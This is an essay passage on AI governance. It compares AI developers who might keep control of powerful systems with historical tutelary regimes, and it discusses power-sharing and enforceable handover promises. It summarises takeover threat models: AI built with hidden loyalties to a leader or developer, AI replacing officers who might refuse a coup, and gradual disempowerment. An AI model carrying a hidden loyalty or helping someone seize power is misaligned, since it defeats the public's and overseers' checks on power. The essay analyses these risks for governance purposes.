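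"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three dangers. Leaders could staff their institutions with AI systems that obey them personally rather than the law. A developer could build a hidden loyalty into systems that armies and ministries later adopt. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is unusually good at hacking, weapons design or strategy. The paper is about coups, but a steward who refused to leave would need much the same help, so by inference the argument applies to stewards too.

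If a ruler needs all twenty of his commanders to help him stay past his deadline, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of obeying, all twenty will obey only about 12 per cent of the time. If machines that always obey replace fifteen of the commanders, the ruler's chance rises to 59 per cent. Real commanders watch one another before deciding, so the true odds would not match these figures closely.

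The result also depends on how developers build the machines. If all fifteen were copies of a system that refuses unlawful orders, they would all refuse and the ruler would fail. Davidson and his co-authors therefore want AI in government and the military to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, and they want outsiders to test it for hidden loyalties. Such a system could check a ruler more reliably than a frightened officer could. But it would do little against a ruler who stayed in power lawfully, as Chiang Kai-shek did after his Assembly exempted him from the term limit.

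*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and co-authors, describes a slower process that needs no plot. States have had reason to look after their citizens because they needed taxpayers, workers and soldiers. Kulveit and his co-authors expect this reason to weaken as AI takes over more of the work, even without a single dramatic advance in the technology. The nearest historical evidence comes from rulers with sources of income other than taxes, such as Myanmar's junta. Even that junta needed soldiers, so the forecast goes well beyond the evidence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, argues that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress.

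Plan A's designers intend it as a good outcome, but it would still leave governments with little need for people's labour. In its scenario, only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. A general strike would then achieve very little. People could still vote and go to court, but they would depend on rules they had obtained while governments still needed their labour. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly argues that agreements to share power after AGI are feasible only if people work on them beforehand.

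AI companies still depend heavily on their employees, but this does not always restrain the person in charge. At OpenAI, the employees had more power than the board that formally oversaw the chief executive, Sam Altman, and they used it to protect him. After the board dismissed him in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had dismissed him then left the board.

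That power may not last. According to Anthropic, its systems completed 26 per cent of its AI research in August 2026 with only general supervision, up from about 1 per cent earlier in the year. A 2026 paper by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and researchers from several AI companies cites this figure, according to a summary on the Greek technology site InfoCom. This suggests that, if the trend continues, a threat by researchers to resign will count for less.

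### Is it the people or the technology that is not ready?

Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the purpose of Plan A as slowing AI down "so the world is ready when it comes". This resembles Sun Yat-sen's case for tutelage, but readiness here can refer to the technology or to the public. Someone can believe the technology is not ready and still think the public is able to govern itself. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, proposes a worldwide halt enforced by an international body, partly to gain time for developing safe methods. The halt would apply to experts and laypeople alike. The enforcing body would have considerable power, but it would not hold a superintelligence that it denied to everyone else.

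Someone who refuses to share control of a powerful AI system on the grounds that others would misuse it is making the readiness argument again. Like any tutelary regime, this steward claims to be competent, well-intentioned and willing to give up control. The AI Futures Project guesses that the heads of the leading AI companies carry on because they think they are "the lesser evil". If that guess is right, they are relying on a comparison with their rivals, and being better than a rival does not give anyone a reason to expect them to hand over control later.

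Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) makes a more modest case for interim terms, arguing that people will design better institutions once they have thought longer, with AI's help. This may well be true, but more thought could always improve a constitution, so the same argument could justify another delay after five years, or fifty. That makes a fixed date especially useful.

Some technical dangers are easier to measure than civic maturity, which is a difference from tutelage. Researchers can test how often a system disobeys instructions or whether it helps someone make a weapon, and others can repeat the tests. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, proposes limits on superintelligence tied to measurable thresholds, including one for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The limits could loosen as confidence in safety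 increased and "as human capabilities grow". The proposal includes no promise to pass control to anyone, and OpenAI accepts that applying the standards will take some judgement.

A good test can show that a system is safe to run, but it cannot settle who should give the system its instructions. A measurement is also of little use if only the steward takes it. According to InfoCom, Hinton and his co-authors want auditors inside the leading companies, and want the companies to be required to report figures such as the share of research that AI does. Outsiders could then see more than the League of Nations could in Iraq.

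### The race with rivals

An AI steward could also say that it must keep control because a rival would otherwise get ahead. Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* quotes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, describing developers who fear slowing down because competitors "could forge ahead". The fear may be justified, as Stalin's fear of Germany was. But the public cannot make a foreign laboratory stop, so if the steward keeps control until the race ends, the people waiting for the handover can do nothing to speed it up.

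Winning the race might not end the emergency either. Forethought wants its project to have at least a short monopoly on AGI, so that it can slow down at dangerous moments. Even then, the project could presumably cite spies and secret projects abroad, which are hard to rule out, as evidence that the emergency continues. The terms would have to state what counts as the end of the race and let somebody other than the steward decide whether it has ended.

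A race can also be a reason to share power, as a foreign threat was for Sun Fo in 1932 and partly for Turkey's leaders in 1945. A steward that needs allies for computer chips or legitimacy might make similar concessions. Plan A would try to end the race by agreement, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* calls a joint regulatory regime with China the plan's linchpin.

### Reasons to doubt the comparison

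Unlike a government, an AI company has no army, and courts can enforce contracts and laws against it. *AGI and World Government* argues that a private company is the least likely kind of developer to become a de facto world government, because its own government could monitor it and take it over by force. Politicians have also begun to act. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, reports that a British member of parliament introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence in September 2026 and that two American legislators announced one of their own. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants the state to take over the companies.

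This is a strong objection as long as the developer is a company. If a government takes over development, it will already have the army and the police, so the comparison with past regimes becomes closer. *Liberty by Design* warns Americans that if they automate their military and executive branch without strengthening the checks on both, they "may never be free again". Forethought thinks other countries could still restrain a leading government by threatening war or withholding chip-making equipment, but forecasts that even this might fail after a large enough intelligence explosion. The government's project might then give power back, but "that would be the project's choice".

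Several companies compete to build advanced AI, whereas people in Taiwan under martial law could not choose another government. Competition makes it hard for any one developer to set terms for the world. *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* proposes keeping development in one or more companies under government rules and encouraging people in many countries to buy shares. This would make Luo Longji's comparison of citizens to shareholders literal, but only people who could afford shares would have a vote. Hinton and his co-authors forecast that a small lead could become decisive if AI greatly accelerated its own development. They also list reasons this might not happen, including limited computer hardware and diminishing returns to research.

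An AI steward might also have less to fear from leaving. Nobody would put a chief executive on trial merely for having run a cautious project, so he would not need the kind of amnesty that dictators seek. He would still be giving up great wealth and influence, and a steward who had broken laws could have the same reason to keep power as a general who fears prosecution.

The historical sample is small and not random. None of the eight juntas that seized power between 2020 and 2023 had completed a handover by March 2026. Even if each had independently had a 31 per cent chance of completing one, all eight would have failed to do so about one time in twenty. Their outcomes were not independent, since juntas in the Sahel copied and supported one another. They also ruled poor countries, several of them at war, and none ran a research company. These cases can show how a promise may fail, but they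 can't be used to estimate how often an AI steward would break one.

### Promises that machines could enforce

AI might also solve the commitment problem. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AGI would make it possible to preserve a detailed statement of goals unchanged and to build institutions that competently pursue those goals for millions of years. Officials die, forget or change their minds, but people could check AI systems against a saved original and replace any that had drifted. If the major powers gave such an institution enough power to defend itself, it could hold them to an agreement long after the people who made it had died. This too is a forecast, and it assumes that developers can make AI reliably follow the goals they give it.

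A steward could use this to make a believable promise to hand over power, by building AI systems that would stop obeying it on a set date and obey an elected successor instead. The successor could bind itself in the same way to leave the former steward alone, which Argentina's elected governments could not reliably do for their generals.

The same technology could enforce permanent rule just as well. *What is lock-in* reports that Riedel regards values as locked in if an AGI singleton holds them and they do not change. A steward that no longer had to bargain with anyone could choose those values itself. This suggests that enforceable commitments favour handover mainly when the steward makes them early, while it still needs other people's consent, and when somebody else checks the systems.

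Forethought's international project includes a more limited safeguard. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt its AI models and divide them among the nine founding countries, at least six of which would have to agree to unlock them. Every founding government would also have switches to shut down the data centres. These measures could stop the United States from seizing the project alone, but they would not stop six governments from agreeing to keep control.

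Perfect enforcement would also preserve mistakes. A machine that enforced Taiwan's emergency provisions as first written would have made Chiang call the session he skipped in 1950. But the same enforcement of the 1954 court ruling would have kept the mainland legislators in their seats, because the justices could not have reinterpreted it in 1990.
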